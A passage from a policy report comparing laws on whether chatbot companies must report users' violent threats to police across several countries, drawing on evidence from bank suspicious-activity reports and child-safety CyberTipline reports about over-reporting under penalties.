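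In March, the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) covered 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. Its key includes a code for emergency reporting to law enforcement, but none of the bills listed as having passed a legislative chamber had that code.

A California proposal, still a bill in April 2026, came closer. It concerns "credible crisis expressions", meaning statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm oneself or others. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the chatbot would respond to the first such statement by showing a warning and referring the user to the 988 line. After a second within 72 hours, it would stop replying until a human moderator had read the exchange and recorded what to do. The operator's published policy would have to provide for suspending accounts and notifying "appropriate contacts or authorities"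 (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026), but the operator would still choose which cases to report to the police.

The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026. The bill would punish companies whose chatbots solicit minors to commit self-harm or violence, and would ban AI companions for minors, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) covers a House bill from June that would require reports of developers' own safety failures, rather than of users' threats.

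Other proposals would make reporting harder. The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model text from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), would stop companies giving police access to chats without a proper warrant. But House members have criticised OpenAI for not sharing the Tumbler Ridge attacker's flagged messages with police, in a letter that Representative Foushee's office published. AP's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that a coalition of prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others on 3 December, asking for stronger safeguards against planning gun violence. Letters like these carry no penalty, but companies can learn from them which kind of mistake officials will blame them for.

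### Canada's current law and Bill C-34

Canada's federal private-sector privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, lets a provider report a user without the user's consent in two ways. Section 7(3)(d) lets it give information to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit. Section 7(3)(e) lets it tell anyone who needs the information because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security, but it must then inform the user in writing without delay.

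Few companies would want to meet that condition by writing to a user they have just described to the police as a possible killer, so the crime route is more attractive, although it needs firmer grounds. Companies are not required to use either route.

After Tumbler Ridge, the government proposed the Safe Social Media Act, which the House of Commons of Canada published as *Bill C-34* (2026) on 10 June. The act would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and put duties on large social media and chatbot services. Five of its provisions are relevant to threats.

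- Section 12 states that operators need not proactively search their services for harmful content.
- Section 17 tells the Commission to issue guidelines on when an operator "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). They would concern content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person.
- Section 51 covers a user who expresses an intention to commit suicide, self-harm or serious violence. The chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human being is available.
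- Section 58(1)(f) makes the operator disclose the criteria and processes, "if any", that it uses to decide whether to notify police.
- Section 58(1)(g) makes it disclose how many notifications it made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. The public version of this safety plan must leave out the circumstances.

The transparency rules don't oblige a company to report anyone. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) also describes them as requiring companies to publish their policies and figures without requiring them to act. A company could comply by disclosing that it has no reporting criteria and has made no reports.

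By contrast, Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a group campaigning against the bill, argues in an *Epoch Times* article on its AI provisions that companies facing vague duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue will monitor more conversations and send doubtful cases to police to be safe. He also suggests that the "crisis intervention services" in section 51 might include the RCMP.

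Part of this goes further than the text. Section 51 directs the *user* to a service and doesn't send the conversation anywhere. The fine is the greater of C$10 million and 3% of gross global revenue. It applies to breaches of the Act, its regulations or the Commission's orders, and ignoring a guideline under section 17 would breach none of these. Due diligence is also a defence.

His argument about monitoring is stronger. A chatbot can interrupt violent users only if software checks everybody's conversations for violent intentions. Section 12 may not help, because it concerns "harmful content", which the bill defines mainly as material that could hurt those who see it, and a private confession doesn't obviously fit. Each interruption would also leave a record that the system recognised a threat, and that record, like a ban, would count against a company that told nobody. The bill could therefore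 lead companies to lower their reporting thresholds without imposing a duty to report, and it gives no immunity to operators that do report.

The guidelines would matter more than their legal status suggests, because a court could treat them as evidence of what a careful company does. Their wording allows a very low threshold, because a 1% chance of murder is certainly "a risk" and, read literally, so is a 0.09% chance. Section 52 also lets the government prescribe by regulation extra measures for users who express violent intentions. Those measures could perhaps include calling the police, in which case Parliament would not vote on the duty to call.

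As of 5 December 2026 the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that one day of public testimony remained and the committee would take up amendments in the new year. The government has a majority and the minister says he is open to changes, but the committee has mainly argued about the ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of hate speech. Prime Minister Mark Carney promised in September that Parliament would deal with AI safety. Karadeglija's *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) notes that he might have meant this bill or a separate one.

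Even if the bill passes quickly, companies will wait for guidance on calling the police. An opposition MP told the House that, by the government's estimates, the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start issuing rules (quoted in Geist 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*).

### The European Union requires reports from hosting services

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act imposes a reporting duty that American and Canadian law lack. When a hosting service learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, it must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. The crime may have already happened, be under way or be likely to happen. Article 18 applies to hosting services of every size, although Van Dort describes it as a rule for large platforms.

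The duty applies on suspicion, a lower standard than belief, and the danger needn't be immediate. A company that systematically breaks the rule risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, so M in the formula is high. But the duty begins only with awareness, and Article 8 bars governments from imposing any general duty to monitor users, so companies still have an incentive not to look. It is also unsettled whether a company is "aware" of something that its software flagged but no employee read.

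Article 18 applies to chatbots only if they provide "hosting", which the Digital Services Act defines as storing information that a user provides, at that user's request. A social network plainly does. A chatbot service saves conversations so that users can return to them, which looks like hosting, at least for the users' own messages, since users don't provide the chatbot's replies. The counter-argument is that people use a chatbot for its answers and the storage is incidental. According to a recital in the EU's AI Act, an AI system can be an intermediary service under the Digital Services Act, but the recital's example is a chatbot that searches the web, and Article 18 doesn't apply to search engines as such. No court has settled the question, but the safer guess is that saved prompts are covered.

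Whether Article 18 of the Digital Services Act applies also matters under privacy law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for passing on personal data, and it may process data about criminal offences only where the law authorises this. Article 18 meets both requirements when it applies. Otherwise, the company has to rely on protecting someone's vital interests, or on its own legitimate interests and a national rule. A GDPR recital treats reporting possible crimes to the authorities as a legitimate interest, but only "in individual cases", which doesn't cover bulk forwarding. The maximum fine for a breach is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

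A European chatbot company risks a large fine if it reads Article 18 of the Digital Services Act too narrowly, and a different large fine if it reads it too broadly. According to its recitals, the Act gives no legal basis for profiling users to look for criminals. These opposing risks give companies more balanced incentives than a duty to report alone would, though a company that can't tell which rule applies may just follow the regulator it fears most.

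### Germany and the United Kingdom

Germany goes further for a short list of crimes, which includes murder, hostage-taking, robbery and arson but not rape. Under section 138 of its Criminal Code, anyone who receives credible information that someone is planning one of these crimes commits an offence by failing to report it while there is still time to prevent it. Telling the intended victim instead of the authorities is enough. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or one year if the failure to report was reckless.

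This duty falls on individuals, because companies can't be convicted under German criminal law. If Darren Zhou had written his messages in Germany, an employee who read them and did nothing could have faced prosecution, which gives reviewers a strong personal reason to report. But arguably no one has "learned" of a threat that only software has detected, so a company could reduce its staff's legal risk by having them read fewer messages. Prosecutors would also struggle to apply the section to a reviewer in San Francisco.

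The United Kingdom has no general duty to report a planned killing, but it makes an exception for terrorism. Under section 38B of the Terrorism Act 2000, a person who has information that might help prevent a terrorist act and fails to disclose it without a reasonable excuse can go to prison for up to ten years. A man's plan to shoot his former girlfriend falls outside that section. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires companies to report users only for child sexual exploitation. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since made voluntary reports easier. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lists preventing crime among the "recognised legitimate interests" that a company may rely on without weighing them against the interests of the person concerned. British law thus lowers F a little, while M depends on reputation and the courts except in terrorism cases.

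### China requires companies to look and to report

Chinese rules leave providers little discretion. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to stop transmitting information that the law prohibits, keep records and report it to the authorities. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, a provider that discovers a user doing something illegal with its service must act against the user, for instance by warning them or suspending the account, and report the activity. Unlike Article 18, the Chinese rules also require providers to search for illegal content, since rules on synthetic content in force since January 2023 make them review what users type as well as what the system generates.

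In China, the duty to report depends on whether content is illegal, and content can be illegal without endangering anyone. Prohibited content includes material that the authorities consider a threat to state power or social order, so a political complaint can trigger the same duty as a murder plan. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan. Companies therefore have good reason to report readily, even when no one is in danger.

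### The rules side by side

The table covers threats of violence only. "Wrongful disclosure" means passing on a user's data without a legal ground.

| | Duty to report | Duty to look | Protection for reporting | Penalty for silence | Penalty for wrongful disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | None | Complete defence for good-faith reliance on the emergency exception, if the Stored Communications Act applies | None in statute; lawsuits possible | Damages, at least $1,000 per successful claimant |
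| Canada, current law | None | None | Legal permission, no immunity | None in statute; lawsuits possible | Privacy complaint, court damages |
| Canada, Bill C-34 | None; guidelines on when companies "should" notify police | No search for harmful content, but chatbots must detect violent intentions | No immunity | None for not notifying; fines for breaking other duties | Unchanged |
| European Union | Yes, for hosting services that suspect a threat to life or safety; unsettled for chatbots | No general monitoring | Legal basis where the duty applies, no immunity | Up to 6% of turnover | Up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |
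| Germany, in addition | Yes, for individuals who learn of certain planned crimes | None | No special immunity | Up to five years in prison | As in the EU |
| United Kingdom | Terrorism only | No general duty | Crime prevention is a recognised ground | Up to ten years in prison, terrorism only | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover |
| China | Yes, for prohibited content and illegal use | Yes | Reporting is a legal obligation | Up to 10 million yuan | Up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover |

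## What happened when banks were punished for reports they failed to file?

For decades, banks have had the kind of duty that lawmakers are now considering for chatbot companies. American law requires them to look for suspicious customers, report them and keep the reports secret, and it punishes banks that fail to do so. A missed report can cost a bank a great deal of money and a false one costs it very little, so banks are the closest real counterpart to the imaginary pressured provider.

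### The American rules

Since 1996, American banks have had to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when they know, suspect or have "reason to suspect" that a transaction of at least $5,000 involves criminal money, evades the reporting rules or has no apparent lawful purpose. They usually have 30 days to file. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, which stores them in a database that police and other agencies can search.

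The words "reason to suspect" mean that a bank can break the rule by overlooking something it should have noticed. Banks must also run a monitoring programme, so unlike chatbot companies, they can't avoid the duty to report by not looking. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors said it had failed to monitor about $18 trillion of customers' transactions over six years.

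Few banks receive a penalty, but some penalties are very large. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists more than $1.3 billion in penalties from three cases, nearly all of it from TD Bank. Twenty years earlier, much smaller fines frightened the industry. Takáts records fines of $25 million for Riggs Bank and $50 million for AmSouth Bank, and notes that no bank was fined for reporting a legal transaction.

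Customers can't easily make a bank pay for a false report either. Under 31 U.S.C. 5318(g)(3), a financial institution that reports a possible violation of law "shall not be liable to any person" for doing so, or for failing to tell the customer. The protection covers claims under federal law, state law and contracts. The statute doesn't mention good faith, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether a bank must act in good faith to be protected. In *Lopez v. First Union* (1997), the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, held that the bank must have a good-faith suspicion that someone may have broken the law. In *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that there is no good-faith requirement, noting that Congress had dropped one from an earlier draft. The First Circuit agreed with the Second in *Stoutt v. Banco Popular* (2003),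 and the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

The disagreement affects the cost of a false report, F. Under the New York reading, F includes no legal damages, even if a bank employee reports a customer out of spite. Under the Florida reading, a bank that reported customers without suspecting them could lose its protection, much as a chatbot company that forwarded unread chats could lose the good-faith defence in the Stored Communications Act. The New York reading gives honest banks little extra protection, because almost any alert can support a suspicion.

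The law also forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them, which stops criminals from moving their money before the police arrive. Wrongly reported customers therefore seldom find out, so the bank avoids complaints as well as lawsuits. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) points out that a bank still risks losing a customer who guesses that it has reported them.

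### From 81,000 reports to millions

In 1997, the first full year of the system, banks and other deposit-taking institutions filed about 81,000 SARs. Unger and van Waarden cite official counts of 163,000 for 2000 and 649,000 for 2007. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a count of 2.193 million for 2025, which is 27 times the 1997 figure.

The consultancy counted 4.105 million reports in 2025 from every kind of business that must file, up 8% from the year before. FinCEN counted 4.8 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. The three-month difference in dates is too small to explain the gap, so the two totals probably follow different counting rules.

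Other countries started with lower reporting rates, and some have caught up. Italian banks filed 53,745 reports in 2013, or about 900 per million inhabitants, while American banks had already passed 2,000 per million by 2007. British businesses of all kinds filed about 860,000 in the year to March 2023, or roughly 12,700 per million people, close to the American rate of 14,000. Britain fines banks less heavily than the United States does, but individual employees there can face up to five years in prison for failing to report.

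Many causes besides fear could produce this growth, and some of them can be roughly sized.

Nearly half of the American total comes from extending the duty to report to more kinds of business. Of the 4.1 million reports in 2025, about 1.9 million came from casinos, money transmitters, brokers and other businesses, most of which had no duty to report in 1997.

Banks also handle more payments. By the Federal Reserve's count, Americans made nearly three times as many non-cash payments in 2021 as in 2000. Over roughly the same period, reports by banks rose thirteenfold, so reports per payment rose about fourfold. Inflation explains some of that increase, because the $5,000 cut-off has not changed since the 1990s and now covers transactions that would have been worth about $2,500 then.

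Not all of the growth in reports was defensive, because crime changed as well. A SAR can concern any suspected crime, and many describe fraud against the bank or its customers. FinCEN counted about 350,000 reports of cheque fraud in 2021 and 680,000 in 2022, after thieves took to stealing cheques from the post.

The two remaining explanations, better software and greater fear, are hard to separate. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked into the growth in reports. The regulators, police and bankers it interviewed mainly gave two reasons: automated monitoring flagged far more activity than staff could spot by hand, and well-publicised penalties against a few banks had made other banks look harder. Looking harder can mean finding more criminals or reporting more doubtful cases. Takáts quotes testimony from 2005 in which FinCEN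 worried that banks were filing reports to avoid scrutiny "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

Some of the growth in suspicious activity reports (SARs) is defensive, but nobody has measured how much. The amount could depend on a few compliance departments, since the ten largest filers sent about 45% of all SARs in fiscal year 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025).

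### Does anyone use the reports?

The figure that critics quote most often is 4%, the median share of suspicious activity reports (SARs) that prompted any follow-up from law enforcement, among banks that kept track. It comes from a survey of 19 banks published in 2018 by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, of which all 19 were members. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 SARs.

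The survey is old, and its sponsor wants lighter rules. More importantly, the 4% counts only SARs that led an investigator to contact the bank, for example with a subpoena for account records, so it doesn't measure how many were useful. An investigator can combine a SAR with other evidence and never contact the bank, or may find it years later while looking into someone else. The survey does show how much banks filter, since their staff dismissed about 24 of every 25 alerts.

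Banks must also file a currency transaction report for every cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not it looks suspicious. In a letter to FinCEN that Orrick (2026) summarises, members of Congress cited a GAO finding that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of these reports. One would expect low use of a form that records ordinary cash deposits, and the figure does not cover SARs.

The government measures how much investigators use the reports. The GAO surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies for a 2020 report and estimated that 72% of their investigators, analysts and prosecutors had used bank reports between 2015 and 2018. It found that smaller police forces used them much less and recommended that FinCEN promote access, which FinCEN agreed to do. FinCEN reports 63.9 million searches of the database in fiscal year 2025. Federal agencies with their own direct connection made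 61.4 million of these, and some of those searches were presumably automatic, so the total doesn't show how many reports anyone read. Of the roughly 1,400 users who answered a satisfaction survey, 90% said the data helped them find new leads. FinCEN warns that the response rate was low and that it had not checked whether satisfied users were more likely to answer.

FinCEN reproduces more informative figures from the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). These investigators searched the database in 94% of their cases, but only 11.7% of the investigations they opened began with a bank report. The IRS opened about 2,700 criminal investigations in 2024, so at that rate some 300 a year begin this way. The FBI's records link 38.8% of its active investigations into complex financial crime to bank reports. Yet the people under investigation in the five FBI programmes that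 FinCEN lists appeared in only about 20,000 SARs, or 0.4% of a year's filings.

Investigators therefore use the reports mostly as an archive, looking up the names of people they already suspect. Takáts's crying-wolf argument applies poorly to these searches, because a weak report on one customer doesn't hinder a search for another. It does apply when officials have to read through reports to find the dangerous ones, as some do. According to the IRS, teams in all 94 federal judicial districts meet regularly to pick out reports worth pursuing. They seized $385.4 million in assets over three fiscal years, which is a real return but a small one for more than 14 million SARs.

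A bank report that goes unread at first can still help to convict a launderer five years after the transaction. An archive of reports about threats typed into a chatbot is far less useful, because a warning about a shooting can't help prevent it unless someone reads the warning before the attack.

### Did heavier penalties make the reports worse?

Takáts tested his theory by comparing American trends in fines, reports and prosecutions. Fines and restitution for all money-laundering offences rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. FinCEN began fining institutions for missing SARs in 2002, and these fines rose from $0.1 million that year to $35 million in 2004. Bank reports grew throughout. Federal prosecutions in which laundering was the most serious charge rose until 1999 and then declined, although the estimated volume of laundering stayed at about 8% of national income. After the attacks of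 September 2001, when the government wanted more from the system, the annual increase in bank reports more than doubled, but prosecutions did not recover.

This is what the theory predicts, but the test is weak. It follows one country for eight years, with no comparison group. Prosecutions began to fall before FinCEN had fined anybody for a missing SAR, so if fines caused the decline, it must have been the earlier and broader rise in fines. Federal agents also moved from financial crime to terrorism after 2001, which would have reduced prosecutions regardless of what banks did. And the count leaves out cases in which a bank report led to a drug or fraud conviction. Takáts describes the evidence as scattered and offers his proposals as material for debate.

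Gara and colleagues had much better data. They followed 736 banks in Italy through 2012 and 2013, 325 of which were inspected. They compared how reporting changed at inspected and uninspected banks, giving most weight to uninspected banks that resembled the inspected ones in size, region, business and past reporting. If the theory held at Italian levels of pressure, inspections should have produced mostly junk reports.

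Inspected banks filed about 18% more reports. Italy's financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports, scores each one's risk from 0 to 5. Reports scoring 3 or more rose by about 1.7 per bank per quarter, and lower-scoring reports rose by about 1.6. So roughly half of the extra reports were high-risk, the same share as among Italian bank reports in general.

If a bank lowers its reporting threshold too far, the added reports should be clearly worse than its usual ones. These banks added reports of about the same quality, which suggests that they had been holding back reports worth sending before the inspection.

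The increase in reports came from inspected banks that the authorities then disciplined, with anything from a reprimand letter to a fine. Inspections that led to no discipline had little effect. Large banks reacted more than small ones. Inspected banks filed 17% more reports that they rated high-risk and only 7% more that they rated low-risk, but the intelligence unit saw no such shift, which casts some doubt on the banks' ratings. The researchers acknowledge that the banks may simply have wanted to look diligent.

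Inspectors don't choose banks at random, and the study's matching can correct only for differences recorded in the data. A high score is an analyst's opinion, not a conviction. The study's biggest limit is that the pressure was mild by American standards. The result fits the rising part of Takáts's curve, but it can't show what a billion-dollar penalty would do.

dalla Pellegrina and colleagues studied Italy a few years earlier, just after a change of rules. In 2009 the country replaced fixed reporting criteria with a "risk-based" approach that asks banks to use their own judgement. Using figures for Italian provinces from 2009 to 2012, the economists estimated how much evidence banks required before reporting, and found that it fell every year. Reports rose faster than banking activity. The intelligence unit dismissed 7.5% of the laundering reports it analysed in 2008 and 20.7% in 2009,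 while the share of reports it had not got round to analysing rose from about 8% in 2008 to 37% in 2011.

Both figures then fell. By 2012 the unit was dismissing 5.4% of the reports it analysed, and the share left unanalysed was back to its 2008 level. The economists credit a new computer system and extra staff at the unit, not better reporting by the banks. If they are right, an agency can cope with a lot of needless reports by getting better at processing them. But a dismissal rate that depends on the agency's software is a poor measure of the banks' accuracy, which also weakens the evidence from the earlier rise.

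The study's estimate of the banks' threshold is also shaky. It divides the number of reports by the number of crimes and treats a high ratio as a sign of a low threshold, so the method almost guarantees a link between a low threshold and many reports.

### The Dutch exception

After the Netherlands made a similar switch to judgement-based reporting in 2005, the number of reports there fell from 50,631 that year to 25,093 in 2007, according to Unger and van Waarden. Banks sent only 5,900 of the 2007 reports, and the country's financial intelligence unit judged 48% of those suspicious after its own checks. Dutch convictions for money laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007, while American convictions per inhabitant declined.

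The two researchers attributed this to penalties and legal culture. The maximum Dutch fine for not reporting was €150,000, and most offenders who paid anything paid less than €11,250. The Dutch government had drafted the new criteria with the banking association and other trade bodies. American companies, by contrast, expected to face prosecutors, lawsuits and unpredictable courts, so they reported whatever might later look bad. The researchers doubted that the United States could follow Takáts's advice to lower its fines, because heavy punishment is part of how the American system works.

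The fall in Dutch reports is less clear than it seems. The count leaves out money-transfer companies, which sent 88% of all Dutch reports in 2007. With them included, the total rose that year from 172,873 to 214,040, because Western Union and MoneyGram had become subject to the reporting duty. The new criteria also raised the cash limit above which banks had to report automatically from €10,000 to €15,000, which alone would have cut the number of reports. Laundering became a separate offence in the Netherlands only in 2001, so convictions would have risen anyway as the first prosecutions reached the courts. The bank reports were good partly because the intelligence unit could check names against police, tax and social security files. That access intruded considerably on privacy, and few other democracies would have accepted it.

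The Netherlands later became something close to the opposite test case. Dutch prosecutors settled with ING for €775 million in 2018 and with ABN AMRO for €480 million in 2021, both over poor money-laundering controls. The number of unusual transactions that banks report has since "risen sharply", according to DNB, the Dutch central bank. The penalties had changed in that time but the legal culture can't have changed much, so penalties probably explained more of the original difference than culture did. DNB's figures don't show whether the extra reports were any good.

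It seems fairly safe to conclude from the Italian and Dutch cases that penalties raise the number of reports, and that modest penalties can do so without lowering the reports' quality. Takáts's prediction that very large penalties ruin the information remains unproven. The American pattern is consistent with it, but no one has compared heavily punished American banks with similar ones that were not.

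### Closed accounts

A bank that keeps reporting the same customer can also close the account. Each new report takes staff time and adds to a record that would look terrible if the customer turned out to be a criminal. Closing the account ends both problems. The safe harbour and the secrecy rule cover the report, and the bank is generally free to choose its customers. Closing the account is like a chatbot company banning a user instead of calling the police, except that the bank normally files a report as well.

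There is little evidence on how often this happens, because banks don't publish their reasons. DNB observed that Dutch banks had tightened their policies on accepting customers and ending relationships as part of the same effort that raised their reporting. In a 2018 report on banks near the Mexican border, the GAO estimated that 80% of them limited or refused accounts for some types of high-risk customer because of the scrutiny those customers attract. Cash-heavy businesses and people who send money abroad are affected most. Neither source separates closures that followed a SAR from closures meant to avoid having to file one.

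Closing an account can also harm the investigation that the report was supposed to help, because the police can no longer track the money. Since 2007, FinCEN has had guidance on how law enforcement can ask a bank in writing to keep an account open.

Banks have usually not explained account closures, delays or restrictions to customers. Many read the secrecy rule as a reason to reveal nothing, although it protects only the report and anything that would reveal its existence. In September 2026, FinCEN and the banking regulators said in a joint statement that a bank may tell a customer that a closure, delay or restriction may relate to suspected fraud, and may ask where the money came from (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026). The statement doesn't change the law, but it could reduce false reports with little effort, because a customer's explanation of a strange payment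 may remove the suspicion before the bank files anything.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

American regulators now accept that banks file too many low-value reports, and have begun to relax the rules. According to Particle News' *Washington Moves to Pare Back Low-Value BSA Reporting*, FAQs that they published in October 2025 say banks need not carry out a separate review 90 days after a SAR to see whether the activity has continued, and need not document a decision not to file. The second change matters more for incentives, because reporting becomes the easy choice if staff have to write a justification for not reporting. But without a record, an examiner will find it harder to tell whether a bank carefully decided not to file or never considered it.

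A larger change is still only proposed. In April 2026 FinCEN and most of the banking regulators proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026) notes that the regulators accept in the proposal that banks can't detect and report every illicit transaction. According to Morrison Foerster, supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures and leave isolated or technical ones alone. In the formula, this would lower M for a single missed report but keep it high for a bank that doesn't monitor at all. The proposal is close to what Takáts recommended, and it would preserve banks' incentive to look for suspicious transactions.

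Banks may at first doubt that examiners will treat isolated failures to report more leniently than systemic ones. FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million in August 2026 for wilful violations, its largest penalty against a broker-dealer. An employee deciding whether to report one odd transfer can't be sure whether an examiner would call a failure to report it "isolated" or "systemic".

Congress is concentrating on the dollar limits. The STREAMLINE Act, which Senate Republicans introduced in October 2025, would raise the limit for cash reports from $10,000 to $30,000, along with some of the limits for SARs. FinCEN's director said in July 2026 that Treasury leaders were discussing both (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). Higher limits would cut the number of reports, but they would exclude payments for being small, not for being less suspicious. A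 terrorist attack or the sale of abuse images may involve only a few hundred dollars.

The lawmakers whose letter Orrick summarises also want banks to use more AI. Software that dismisses false alerts more accurately would reduce needless reports, but software that only writes reports faster would increase them, because in Takáts's model a lower cost of filing makes banks more tempted to file on everyone.

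There is no evidence yet that the new guidance or the proposed programme rules have reduced defensive reporting. The record total for 2025 can't show whether they have, because the guidance came out in October of that year and the rules were still proposals at the end of October 2026.

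## What have mandatory child-safety reports produced?

American online companies must report child sexual abuse material and a few related crimes against children, but unlike banks, they don't have to look for these crimes. They still send tens of millions of reports a year to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit, sorts the reports and makes them available to police around the world.

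### A duty to report, but not to look

The duty comes from section 2258A of the federal criminal code, *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), and begins when a provider obtains "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence. Under subsection (f), a provider doesn't have to monitor anyone or scan for abuse material. Reporting is optional if an offence only seems planned or imminent, so even under this strict law providers can choose whether to report most crimes that haven't happened yet, as they can with threats of violence.

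Section 2258B bars civil claims and criminal charges against a provider over its reporting, except for intentional, reckless or similar misconduct. A false report therefore does the provider little harm, so F is close to zero in the threshold formula.

M comes partly from fines for knowingly and wilfully failing to report. The REPORT Act of May 2024 raised the maximum for a first failure from $150,000 to $850,000 for companies with at least 100 million monthly users, and to $600,000 for smaller ones. Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers* gives the new maximum for repeat failures as $1 million, up from $300,000. The fines and the immunity lower the threshold only for material the company already knows about. A company isn't fined for failing to look, or for an honest misjudgement, which isn't wilful.

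The provider also has "sole discretion" over what goes into the report, including whether to give the user's name, the internet address or the image itself. A company can be fined for not sending a report, but not for sending one that is nearly empty.

Congress has a constitutional reason not to require companies to search their users' files. The Fourth Amendment usually requires the government to get a warrant for a search, but it doesn't restrict searches that a private company makes for its own purposes. If a law forced companies to scan everybody's files, defendants could argue that the companies were acting as agents of the state, and courts might throw out the evidence. In *United States v. Richardson* (2010), a federal appeals court rejected that argument about AOL's scanning because AOL had chosen to scan.

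Under the same amendment, it also matters whether an employee has looked at the picture. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to known abuse images, but nobody at Google had opened them. The appeals court for the western states held that police needed a warrant to open them. Another appeals court had decided the opposite on similar facts in *United States v. Miller* (2020). Where *Wilson* applies, a company that reports a picture automatically saves a few seconds of an employee's time, but the police then have to apply for a warrant they would not have needed if the employee had looked.

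Most large companies search anyway, because abuse images drive away users and advertisers and can ruin a company's reputation. Reporting many of them is also good publicity. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, Meta (2026) presents its report totals as proof of its commitment and investment. NCMEC told Grassley that many companies "regularly tout" their numbers without admitting that millions of the reports lack basic information, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). If a company gets credit for volume, its cost per report, K, may even be negative.

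### What the totals count

| Year | Reports to the CyberTipline | What affected the number |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 4,560 | First year |
| 2022 | Just over 32 million | |
| 2023 | 36.2 million | Record |
| 2024 | 20.5 million | Meta bundled duplicates and encrypted more messages |
| 2025 | 21.3 million | Includes 1.1 million reports from Amazon's AI division |

Reports to NCMEC fell by 15.7 million in 2024, to 20.5 million, but the number of offenders surely didn't fall by almost half. Meta used to send a separate report each time somebody shared the same viral picture, and with NCMEC's help it began grouping the copies into one. NCMEC calculated that the 20.5 million reports covered 29.2 million incidents, so bundling accounts for about 8.7 million of the drop.

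The other 7 million missing incidents are harder to explain. Encryption probably accounts for some of them. Meta began encrypting Messenger conversations by default in December 2023, so it can no longer read or scan them to find and report the abuse that continues there.

Europe provides clearer evidence that the totals depend on how much platforms search. In December 2020, EU privacy rules began to bar platforms from voluntarily scanning private messages, and reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58% until lawmakers passed an exemption. The fall reflects less scanning, since a privacy rule would not have reduced offending by that much. According to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*, the exemption expired on 3 April 2026, and in July the Council of the EU announced that it would return until April 2028 but would not cover some encrypted messages.

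Changes in what companies must report have affected the number of reports just as much. The REPORT Act made it mandatory, rather than voluntary, for companies to report child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children for sex. Platforms sent 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC's Staca Shehan told senators that the 2025 figure is closer to the true scale of the crime (*Testimony of Staca Shehan*, 2026). Reports of enticement rose about two and a half times in one year, to 1.4 million.

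Some of that increase is real crime that companies had known about but not reported, but the quality of the new reports is doubtful. NCMEC found "consistency and quality issues" in nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports on enticement and trafficking, or roughly four fifths of all the reports in those two categories. The number of reports also depends on how a company defines enticement. Snap, which owns Snapchat, used to mark a conversation as enticement whether or not there was evidence that the suspect knew the other person was a child. Snap (2026) told Grassley that its enticement reports fell by more than half after it began to take such evidence into account.

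Axios' *Blackburn presses Big Tech on REPORT Act compliance* (2025) noted that Microsoft, Google, Discord and X had all filed fewer reports since the Act, and that Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to know why. A company's reports could fall because it has stopped looking for abuse, encrypted its service or stopped sending useless reports.

### Amazon's million reports

NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Newspapers and at least one senator's office took the rise in the first half of 2025 as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images.

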